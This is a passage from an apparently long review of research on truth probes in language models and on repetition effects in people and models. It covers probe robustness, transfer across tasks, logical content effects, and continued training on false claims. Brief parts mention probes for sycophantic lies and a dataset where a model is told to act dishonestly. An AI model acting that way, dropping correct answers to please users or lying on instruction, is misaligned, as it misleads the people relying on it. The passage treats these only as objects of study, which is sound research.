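For each altered set, they trained new probes on some of the altered statements and tested them on the rest. Levinstein and Herrmann, by contrast, tested negation with probes trained mostly on affirmative statements, and those probes failed. A probe trained on clean text might fail on misspelled text only because misspelling shifts the activations. Training a new probe on the misspelled text allows for that shift. If the new probe also fails, true and false statements have become harder to separate, at least for that kind of probe in that layer.

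Haller and colleagues used a linear probe, a small neural network and a method called P(True), which asks the model whether a statement is correct and takes the probability of its answer. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is higher for text the model predicts less well. They checked this measure on OLMo, whose training text is public, by counting how often each six-token sequence in a statement occurs in that text, averaging the counts and taking the logarithm. Across the different versions of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the result had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity, so statements with higher perplexity tended to have less similar text in the training data.

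On the original statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. As perplexity rose, AUC fell. To compare models, Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUC against average perplexity, with one point for each version of the dataset. A steeper downward slope means a more fragile signal. These are some of the slopes for the neural-network probe, with standard errors:

| Model | Azaria and Mitchell's statements | MMLU |
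|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 ± 0.08 | −1.30 ± 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 ± 0.17 | −0.49 ± 0.24 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that models tell true statements from false ones by their superficial resemblance to the training text. The Llama and OLMo results fit this conclusion, but Gemma shows no clear decline on MMLU. A flat slope can result from a weak initial signal as well as a robust one. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC started at only 0.59 and so could not fall much further. The linear probe for Gemma-3 4B has a slope of 0.00 and a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets, which is what a probe that never worked would produce.

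The steep slope for the largest Llama is also hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but if they had standardized both AUC and perplexity within each model, no slope could be below −1. The slopes may partly reflect how much the changes raised each model's perplexity, since the same loss of AUC gives a steeper slope when perplexity rises less. They are therefore weak evidence that larger models have more fragile truth signals.

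The decline also affects facts the model knows. On the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly, the neural-network probe had a higher AUC than on the full set, but the slope was no flatter (−0.67, against −0.53 for the full set).

### Results that familiarity does not explain

Haller and colleagues found that the truth signal was not consistently more robust on MMLU topics that the training text covers well, and in several cases it was less robust. This suggests that familiarity does not protect the signal. The following figures are for Llama 3.1 8B.

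| Topic | Perplexity of the original text | Original AUC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 5.0 | 0.77 | −2.25 |
| High school US history | 6.3 | 0.81 | −1.80 |
| High school world history | 8.5 | 0.83 | −2.04 |
| Marketing | 15.4 | 0.91 | −0.79 |
| Sociology | 16.0 | 0.80 | −0.57 |
| Electrical engineering | 19.3 | 0.64 | −0.20 |

Question length may explain some of this. The world history questions are more than ten times as long as the sociology ones, and long texts tend to have lower perplexity because the earlier words help to predict the later ones. Low perplexity on a history question may therefore be a poor measure of how well the training text covers history. Electrical engineering also starts from a low AUC. The comparison doesn't support the idea that good coverage makes knowledge robust, though it doesn't show that coverage makes knowledge fragile either.

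Translation is a clearer exception. It lowered AUC considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so the loss cannot come from unexpected wording. The cause may be that machine translation sometimes changes a sentence's meaning, which would make some labels wrong. Alternatively, the model may know less in French and Spanish, but *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) makes a large gap less likely. It tested 12 models on professional translations of TruthfulQA into Spanish, Basque, Catalan and Galician, and found that their answers were only somewhat less truthful than in English.

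Negation did not change average perplexity or the AUC of the retrained probes, but it made P(True) less accurate. Haller and colleagues infer that the earlier failures on negation came from the probes and not from the models. They are right in the sense that the models' activations still separate true negated statements from false ones. But the direction that separates them may differ from the one for affirmative statements, and a retrained probe would not reveal the difference.

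### Typos and comprehension

The results for typos have two possible explanations. The model might understand a misspelled sentence but represent its truth more weakly, or it might not understand the sentence. Only the first would show that the truth signal depends on familiar wording. A person who can't read a sentence can't judge whether it is true either, but that doesn't mean they confuse truth with familiarity.

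There is good evidence that misspelling affects models' comprehension. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that models recover the meaning of scrambled words gradually from layer to layer, almost completely when the scrambling is light and less well as it gets heavier. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that help repair typos. It also finds that typos disrupt an early-layer head that normally detects sentence boundaries.

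Haller and colleagues chose the best layer to probe using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs extra layers to repair a misspelled word, it may compute the sentence's truth after the probed layer, which would make the signal seem weaker than it is. Typos can also change the claim, since a single edit can turn Iran into Iraq or an atomic number of 1 into 7.

P(True) fell as well, so the model's own judgements got worse along with the probes. This fits a loss of comprehension, but a weaker truth signal would have the same effect. To help distinguish the two, researchers could train a second probe on the same misspelled statements to detect something other than truth, such as whether the city is in Europe. The likely cause would be a loss of comprehension if both probes lost accuracy at the same rate, and a weaker truth signal if only the truth probe did.

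Rewording without errors avoids some of these problems. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on a model's original answers had an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, but the rewording only put a phrase such as "To be precise" in front of the answer. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used stronger changes, including new sentence structures and translation into another language and back. An "honesty direction" that had separated the original cases almost perfectly fell to AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59. The models had been further trained on incorrect answers, so the direction may have captured a by-product of that training. Nobody refitted it to the reworded questions, so the drop shows that this direction depends on the wording it was fitted to, but it does not show that the models lost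 the distinction.

### One truth direction or many

Changing the task is a harder test than changing the wording. If a model has one general truth signal, a probe trained on simple facts should also work on quiz answers and arithmetic.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that whether truth probes work on negated statements depends on the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in the version of that model trained to follow instructions. But they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard because random guessing would score about 0.5.

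This does not conflict with Haller and colleagues' finding that negation does no harm in Llama 3.1 8B, because their retrained probes could use a different direction for negated statements.

Bao and colleagues also took probes trained on simple statements and tested them on question-answer pairs from MMLU. These probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than probes trained on MMLU itself. On TriviaQA, 55% of Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers were correct. A probe classified 80% of the sampled answers as true, and 64% of those were correct. The signal therefore transfers to new tasks, but more than a third of the TriviaQA answers classified as true were wrong.

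Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They trained a probe on each of seven sets of questions to predict whether a model's own answer was right. Probes for general knowledge worked on each other's questions, but probes for biology and mathematics did not transfer well. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Training on six tasks gave poor results on the seventh, even when the probe could send different inputs to different classifiers. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. No pair had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

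Part of the disagreement comes from what the probes classify. Bao and colleagues trained theirs on statements written by other people, while Azizian and colleagues trained theirs on the model's own answers. As the previous section explained, a probe can predict whether a quiz answer is right by detecting how familiar the subject is to the model. This cue would help with other general-knowledge questions but not with sums, which have no famous or obscure subject. We would therefore expect the pattern of transfer that Azizian and colleagues found if their quiz probes relied partly on familiarity.

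### Why poor transfer does not show that a signal is missing

A probe trained on one task can do badly on another even when the two tasks share a perfect truth signal. Suppose activations have three coordinates, and the first represents truth in every task. In quiz answers, the second coordinate also varies with truth, so true answers are at (1, 3, 0) and false ones at (−1, −3, 0). In arithmetic, the third coordinate varies with truth, while the second is 1 or −1 for reasons unrelated to truth. True sums are then at (1, ±1, 3) and false ones at (−1, ±1, −3).

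The difference between the means gives a quiz probe along (1, 3, 0) and an arithmetic probe along (1, 0, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 1/10. When we apply the quiz probe to arithmetic, true sums score 4 or −2 and false ones score 2 or −4, so the AUC is only 0.75. Yet the first coordinate alone would classify every case in both tasks correctly.

It is just as easy to mistake two unrelated directions for a general truth direction. Suppose the tasks share no truth direction, with true and false quiz answers at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and true and false sums at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on both tasks can still classify everything correctly by using the direction (1, 1), which is only the sum of the two separate directions.

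Both examples matter for interpreting Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, who argue that general and task-specific directions exist side by side. They used true and false statements of five kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
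| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds of statement worked well on the others. But these probes were barely better than guessing (AUC about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its original answer to agree with the user. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, it did well on every one. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single kind of statement fails to find it.

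Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all their tasks together, and it did almost as well as the separate probes. But they drew the opposite conclusion, because adding up the separate probes worked equally well, as it would if the directions had almost nothing in common. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general direction may be a combination of specific ones. Success on a mixture that includes the target task therefore cannot show whether a probe has found one general direction or combined several specific ones. Transfer to tasks left out of training is a better test. Training on six tasks was not enough for such transfer in Azizian and colleagues' work, but Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and others in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets did generalize to new tasks.

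The evidence for dataset-specific directions is more direct. Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until they had removed most of the shared information. Probes fitted to what remained could still separate true from false within their own dataset but did little better than chance on others.

Specific directions were also better at steering the model toward correct answers. Ying and colleagues pushed Llama-8B's activations along each direction while it processed 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised the odds of the right answer against a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and they provide no evidence that the model uses the general direction when it answers factual questions.

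### How to compare two probes

Ying and colleagues also argue that ordinary cosine similarity makes probes look more different than they are. The activations they studied have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably in fewer than 100, and a probe's weights in the other dimensions hardly affect its scores. They therefore compare two probes $\mathbf{w}_A$ and $\mathbf{w}_B$ by

$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B)=\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

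where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. For example, suppose activations vary only along the first of two coordinates. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, which makes them look like near opposites. The corrected value is 1, because they rank every statement in the same order.

The corrected measure accounts for 98% of the variation in how well probes transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly to be expected, because the corrected measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on that data is nearly perfect, another probe with similar scores must do well too. The result shows that low cosines are poor evidence of separate truth signals, but it does not explain why some pairs of probes give similar scores and others don't.

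### What the general direction tracks

Transfer among the five kinds of statement may not be evidence of a truth signal, because a signal of expected content could also transfer among them. The claim about Frodo is true only within a story, and the statement about telling the jury the correct information describes right conduct, with no way to check whether it happened. But a reader would expect both, just as they would expect "A triangle has three sides." Ying and colleagues had Gemini write plausible-sounding false versions for most of the dataset, but they did not match the true and false statements on perplexity or corpus frequency.

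Their probe trained on everything cannot be tracking truth value alone, either. In one of its datasets, the model is instructed to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies because they break that instruction. A direction that tracked only truth value would get these labels backwards. The probe did well on this dataset, so its direction must also reflect the instruction.

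### Harder facts and simple sums

Poulis and colleagues provide better evidence on familiarity, because they varied the difficulty of a task while keeping the facts the same. All their factual tasks used the locations of cities. The easiest involved one or two cities, and harder ones required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They also used sums with one, two or three operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52".

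In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth signal emerged later for sums and longer lists than for statements about one or two cities, which suggests that the model has to work out the answer first. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model therefore does represent whether the longer statements are true, but the probe trained on shorter lists barely detects it. Even probes trained on sums with two or three operations separated true sums from false ones poorly. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could do these calculations, so the poor separation may be due to the model being unable to do them.

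Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the truth direction. For simple facts, the direction found when the model only reads a statement is almost at right angles to the one found when it is asked "Is the following correct?" With the question included, probes trained on two-operation sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple facts. This result may come partly from probing at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer yes or no.

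In the most telling result, which involved no question, a probe trained only on one-operation sums had an average AUC of 0.96 at layer 25 across affirmative city statements, negated ones and pairs joined by "and". Even if it was perfect on two of these three sets, it must have reached at least 0.88 on the third. It therefore did well on negated statements, where a probe that detected only expected endings would have failed. Because it was trained on sums, it also could not have learned to rely on associations between cities and countries. This is good evidence for a signal of correctness separate from both word association and expected wording, at least for simple facts in one model. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

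### Bad arguments with believable conclusions

Researchers can also use logic to separate correctness from believability. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, assuming canines exist, although its conclusion is false. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" is invalid, although its conclusion is true.

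People tend to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions, and *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports the same tendency in language models. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause in the models' activations. They wrote 1,280 arguments about groups such as labradors, dogs and canines, and called a conclusion plausible if it was true in the real world. Qwen2.5-32B had the following accuracy when it judged validity without reasoning step by step:

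| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 100% | 61% |
| **Invalid argument** | 68% | 98% |

The model was 39 percentage points less accurate on valid arguments when the conclusion was false, and 31 points less accurate on invalid arguments when the conclusion was true. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the average of these two drops, 0.35, the content effect. It would be 0 if the truth of the conclusion made no difference and 1 if the model judged validity by that alone.

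They then used average activations to compute two directions, one separating arguments the model called valid from those it called invalid, and one separating statements it called true from those it called false. In the layers where these directions controlled the model's answers, their cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models. The validity direction was much less similar to directions for whether a request is harmless and for which of two categories contains the other, with absolute cosine similarities of at most 0.17. So the similarity is not just a general yes-or-no signal, although "valid" and "true" are also closer in meaning than the other labels.

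Pushing activations along the direction for true statements often changed the model's verdict on whether an argument was valid. Pushing them along the direction for valid arguments could also change its verdict on whether a statement was true. Across models and prompts, the content effect was larger where the two directions were more alike. Bertolazzi and colleagues also took the difference between the average activations in the two tasks and added it to Qwen2.5-32B's activations while the model judged arguments. The content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, and accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%.

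Reasoning step by step also reduced the content effect, to 0.10, but did not make the directions less alike. The model can apparently judge validity correctly through its written steps while its activations still mix validity with the truth of the conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the mixing comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises, so valid arguments for false conclusions are rare.

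The bias could come from either truth or familiarity, because the conclusions tested do not separate the two. "Some dogs are canines" is true and easy to believe, while "Some dogs are cats" is false and absurd. Arguments that end in popular misconceptions or surprising truths would separate them. Models should be too ready to accept bad arguments for surprising truths if truth causes the bias, and for popular misconceptions if familiarity does.

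## Repetition and the illusory truth effect in people and models

Repeating a claim makes it more familiar but no truer, so psychologists have used repetition for almost fifty years to test whether people's judgements of truth depend on familiarity. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had college students rate the validity of 60 statements over three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. The students rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether the statements were true or false.

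The usual explanation for the illusory truth effect is fluency, the ease with which a person processes something. On this account, described in *The Trajectory of Truth*, people find a repeated statement easier to read and mistake that ease for a sign that the statement is accurate. The best evidence is an experiment cited by Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After people learned to associate fluency with falsehood, repetition made statements seem less true to them. But fluency may not fully explain the effect, because *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* reports mixed results for other ways of making a statement easier to read, such as increasing its visual contrast.

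According to a newer explanation, the referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, which makes the statement seem more coherent. In a language model, the nearest counterpart to fluency would be low perplexity, and the nearest to these links would be strong associations between words.

Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies of 31,184 people. Studies with small samples tended to find larger effects, which often happens when researchers don't publish disappointing results. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). This is a small effect by the usual conventions, and it varied considerably between studies, depending partly on what people did when they first encountered a statement. Ye and colleagues also cite work in which clearly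 labeling a statement "false" removed the effect, while labeling it as disputed by fact-checkers did little to reduce it.

### When people know better

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition makes statements seem truer even when people know the right answer. Psychologists had long assumed that it affects only claims people know little about. In one experiment, 39 people judged 176 statements as true or false. According to *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, half were about things most people know ("The Pacific Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth") and half were about things most people don't ("Billy the Kid's last name is Garrett"). Participants had already seen half of the statements once.

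Fazio and colleagues compared two accounts of how people reach a verdict. In one, people consult their knowledge first and rely on fluency only if they can't recall anything relevant. In the other, a feeling of fluency settles the matter, and people search their memory only when that feeling is absent. Let $K$ be the chance that someone recalls the relevant fact, $F$ the chance that they go by fluency, and $G$ the chance that they guess "true" if they have neither. The probability that they call a false statement true is then

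$$\text{knowledge first:}\quad (1-K)\,[F+(1-F)\,G]$$

$$\text{fluency first:}\quad F+(1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

The two accounts differ most for statements that people know to be false. As an invented example, suppose $K$ is 0.9, $G$ is 0.5, and repetition raises $F$ from 0.1 to 0.4.

| Account | New false statement called true | Repeated false statement called true |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | 5.5% | 7% |
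| Fluency first | 14.5% | 43% |

Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first account fitted their data better than the knowledge-first account. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this comparison. It points out that their knowledge-first model could not separate fluency from guessing, because both lead to the answer "true". The model also assumed that people recall a fact equally easily whether a statement agrees with it or contradicts it. But a contradictory statement has less in common with the remembered fact, and noticing the contradiction takes an extra step. With both problems fixed, the two accounts explained the data from earlier studies about equally well.

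The reassessment then collected new data from 324 people, using plainly implausible false statements. If fluency came first, repetition should have raised belief in these statements as much as in any others. The results strongly favored the knowledge-first account. Repetition may therefore raise belief mainly when people lack the relevant knowledge or have trouble recalling it, though the disagreement with the 2015 results remains unresolved.

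### Whether a higher rating is a belief

People may rate a repeated claim as truer without believing it any more than before. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, argue that a belief should also lead to other beliefs and guide decisions. If repetition only makes a claim feel familiar, it might raise the rating people give an experimenter and have no other effect.

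The experiment used 24 pairs of statements. In each pair, the first statement was a false premise that implied the second was true or false. For example, "The Tour de France has been held every year since its inception in 1903" implies that the race took place during both world wars, which it did not. Another premise, that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, implies that the space shuttle Columbia did not break up over Texas in 2003, although it did.

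In their second experiment, 286 people first rated how interesting some of the premises were, knowing that some statements would be false. Later they rated the truth of the implied statements, which they had not seen before. Reading a premise raised the ratings of statements it supported and lowered the ratings of statements it contradicted. Familiarity with the topic could explain the increases but not the decreases. The effect on implied statements was somewhat smaller than the ordinary illusory truth effect on the premises (0.38 against 0.53 in their regressions).

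One explanation is that people partly believe whatever they read. *Illusory implications* traces this idea to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who proposed that people at first believe any idea they entertain and must then "unbelieve" it. This is close to the view of Spinoza's that Geach mentioned. Mikell and Powell also allow that people may remember a premise but forget that they read it in an experiment, and so treat it as a fact they picked up elsewhere. Either way, their test is stricter than a rating. It also works well for language models, because a model that has come to believe a claim should change its answers about what the claim implies.

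### Repetition within a conversation

A claim can be repeated in a language model's training text, which changes the model's weights, or in a conversation with the model, which does not.

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by a version of GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness, and then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first. GPT-3 retains no information between prompts, so the second prompt included its earlier ratings.

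The extra ratings test for mere exposure, the tendency to respond more favorably to anything familiar. If repetition raises every rating, its effect is not specific to truth. Griffin and colleagues found that repetition raised only truth ratings. For a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, the increase was 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. There was no increase when participants had also rated the statement's truth the first time. For GPT-3, this may be because it could copy its earlier truth rating from the prompt.

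GPT-3 was a poor judge of truth to begin with. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average of 6.0 out of 6, while people gave it 2.0. That version of GPT-3 is now out of date, and it was unclear whether the effect would appear in newer models or with other prompts. To find out, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested the same 100 statements on four newer models. They classified 65 of the statements as false, 25 as true and 10 as matters of opinion.

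They told each model to act as a Twitter user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once. The model had to comment on, reshare or ignore each post. In the same conversation, it then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. Each conversation used only one type of rating: truth, importance, interest or cheerfulness (which they call sentiment).

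Bouleimen and colleagues made ten sets of feeds for each statement and ran each set three times. They tested three of the models at two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, and the fourth at one. In all, they collected 336,000 ratings. Temperature made no real difference, and identical runs gave practically identical ratings, so the data amount to far fewer than 336,000 independent observations.

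To describe the effect of repetition, they fitted a line for each model and type of rating:

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + (r-4)\times\text{tilt}$$

Here $r$ is a statement's average rating when the model had not seen it before, and $r'$ is its average rating after repetition. The offset is the change for a statement that starts at 4, the middle of the scale. The tilt measures how the change depends on the starting point. For truth ratings by Gemma-3-4b at the higher temperature, the offset is 0.868 and the tilt is −0.365. A statement that starts at 2 therefore rises to

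$$2 + 0.868 + (2-4)\times(-0.365) \approx 3.6$$

while one that starts at 6 rises only to about 6.1. Before repetition the two statements are 4 points apart, and afterwards they are about 2.5 points apart. Repetition does more than raise truth ratings in general, then. It also makes statements that Gemma rated as false harder to tell from ones it rated as true. The limit of 7 points does not explain this, because the results barely changed when Bouleimen and colleagues left out statements that started above 6.

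They also estimated the average difference between repeated and new statements with a second statistical model that accounts for variation between statements and between feeds.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
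| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

(The changes in truth and importance for GPT-5-nano are not statistically significant. All the others are.)

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. Qwen's importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings, so they attribute the increase to mere exposure. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change, although it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

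The case for Gemma is weaker than it looks from the averages. In the simpler regression, its offset is 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance, so a statement that starts mid-scale gains about the same amount on both. The averages differ mainly because Gemma rated new statements higher for importance (about 4.5) than for truth (about 3.8), and repetition adds less to ratings that are already high. From the same starting point, only interest clearly rose less than truth, though there was a moderate difference for cheerfulness.

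The models could also reshare the repeated post, and a model that has just shared a claim with its followers may rate it as true to be consistent, not because the claim is familiar. In Bouleimen and colleagues' sample conversation, the model ignored a post about women who see extra colors in the first three feeds, reshared it in the last two, and then rated it "possibly true". Mikell and Powell worried about the same problem in their first experiment, where people judged whether the premises were true before they judged the implications. They solved it by asking for ratings of interest instead. A similar change would help here. It would also help to include statements the model had seen once, because comparing five exposures with none can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of seeing a claim at all.

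Ratings also depended on the rest of the feed. Differences between sets of feeds account for about 25% of the variation in ratings, as much as differences between the statements. Bouleimen and colleagues could not identify what in the feeds was responsible. It may be the number of false posts, since Ravfogel and colleagues found that false sentences lower the probability of a correct answer to a later question.

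The result for GPT-5-nano may be the most informative, because its truth ratings did not rise by a statement's fifth appearance, while those of two other models rose by a whole point. By then, the statement should be easy for any of these models to predict, so making wording more predictable does not automatically make a model judge a claim to be true. GPT-5-nano may still be open to other kinds of influence. Bouleimen and colleagues cite research by Geng and others in which the larger GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion, but a discussion supplies arguments as well as repetition.

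These experiments measured only the models' responses to claims, not their activations, so Gemma's internal truth signal could have risen along with its ratings or stayed the same.

### Repetition in training

Griffin and colleagues considered exposing GPT-3 to their statements through training, but decided against it because this seemed more like learning facts at school than hearing a claim in a laboratory. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) ran a training experiment of this kind. They continued training four versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on new text, as developers do to keep a model up to date.

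The text covered 52 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one:

| Question | Correct answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Marseille |
| What animal runs the fastest? | Cheetah | Tiger |
| What is the atomic number of gold? | 79 | 78 |

Churina and colleagues had the claims written up in the style of encyclopedia entries, news reports, social media posts, forum posts and academic papers. One forum post gives advice on handling the rubber ball used in hockey, though the correct word is "puck". They varied the share of passages that gave the false answer from 10% to 100%.

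To measure what a model believes, they compared the probabilities it gives to the two answers. If $x$ is the question, $y^+$ the correct answer and $y^-$ the false one, the measure is

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x)$$

For example, if a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Marseille" 0.03, the difference in log probability is $\log 20$, or about 3. If training swaps the two probabilities, the difference becomes −3. Churina and colleagues say that a model believes the correct answer if the difference is positive and the false one if it is negative.

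The models also answered the questions in several formats, and their answers were sorted into correct, false and ambiguous. The share of false answers rose with the share of false passages.

| Share of training passages that were false | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% |
| 0.5 | 27–33% |
| 0.9 or 1 | over 55%, and up to about 64% in the largest model |

Usually, 25% to 35% of answers were ambiguous, whatever the share of false passages. Churina and colleagues conclude that repetition replaces one answer with another instead of making the model less sure.

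The figures also suggest that the models mostly reproduced the frequencies in their new training text. When the share of false passages was 0.1, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 64% correct answers, 8% false ones and 28% ambiguous ones. Excluding the ambiguous answers, 11% were false, which almost matches the share of false passages. At a share of 0.5, the same calculation gives 36% to 51%, depending on the model. Krestnikov's models did much the same with coherent errors, and the errors here were also coherent, since every false passage gave the same wrong answer to a question. The original training seems to have had surprisingly little effect. It must have included many statements that Paris is the capital of France, yet about 12,000 steps of further training, at no more than 1,024 tokens each, largely overrode it.

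A model's preference for one answer often stayed steady over a long stretch of training and then reversed quickly. When every passage was false, preferences had visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps. The model's answers to some questions were much easier to corrupt than its answers to others, even though the conditions were the same for every question.

### Where the false answer appears

Churina and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to find where in the model the false answer overtakes the correct one. The method takes the model's last step, which turns the residual stream into scores for each possible next token, and applies it at earlier layers. The result indicates which answer would score higher if the model stopped there. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the false answer overtook the correct one mostly in layers 25 to 36. By the last layer, the correct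 answer's score was on average 7.3 points lower than the false one's when all the passages were false, 4.5 points lower when 90% were false, and 1.5 points lower when half were. When only 10% were false, it was 3 to 4 points higher.

For the question about the fastest animal, "cheetah" stayed ahead of "tiger" until about layer 28 but ended 11.5 points behind. Churina and colleagues suggest that the model still retrieves the correct fact but does not retain it. If so, a truth probe in the middle layers might still detect the right answer in a model that always outputs the wrong one.

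But the logit lens results can't support such a strong conclusion. At layer 0, the model has not yet combined information between tokens, so the vector at the last position depends only on the last token of the prompt. The lens already puts "cheetah" 18 points ahead at that layer, so the early scores must reflect something about the words themselves, not the question. In the middle layers, the average over all 52 questions is close to zero, so the lens shows no general preference for the correct answer there. And since models prepare their output in the late layers, a change of answer would show up there wherever it started.

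Churina and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect of the false training by patching. They ran the same question through a model without that training, copied its activations at one layer into the corrupted model, and checked whether the correct answer became more probable than the false one again. At best, this corrected 56.8% of the corrupted answers. Patching worked best in the last layers and less well the more strongly the model favored the false answer. The experiment shows that late activations affect which answer is more probable. It is weaker evidence about where the model stores the false claim, because they patched only the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

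### Learning a claim or learning its wording

The main problem with using $\Delta LL$ to measure belief is that it only compares how likely two continuations are. An actor who has rehearsed the line "The capital of France is Marseille" a thousand times can complete it easily without believing it. Churina and colleagues trained their models to predict sentences that contain the false answers, so those answers were bound to become more probable. We would expect a negative difference whether a model had come to believe the claim or had only learned what this sort of text contains. The models' written answers don't show which of these happened either, because they come from the same probabilities.

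The false answers appeared in several question formats, so the models had learned more than a single sentence. Changing the language is a better test than changing the wording, because a model that has learned that Marseille is the capital should give that answer in Russian too. When Churina and colleagues asked the questions in Russian, correct answers became less common, as in English, but the models' answers became more ambiguous instead of shifting to the false claim. Some of what the models learned therefore seems to depend on the English text, though their Russian may also have been too weak to express the new claim clearly.

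Another test is closer to the one Mikell and Powell used on people. Churina and colleagues gave the models their own false answers and asked for the reasoning behind them. After a short period of training, the 7-billion-parameter model explained that helium has the atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". Helium has two protons. The prompt contained the false answer and asked the model to justify it, and a model can justify a claim it would otherwise reject, so the explanation doesn't establish that a false belief had spread to a related fact. Asking how many protons helium has, without mentioning its atomic number, would be a better test.

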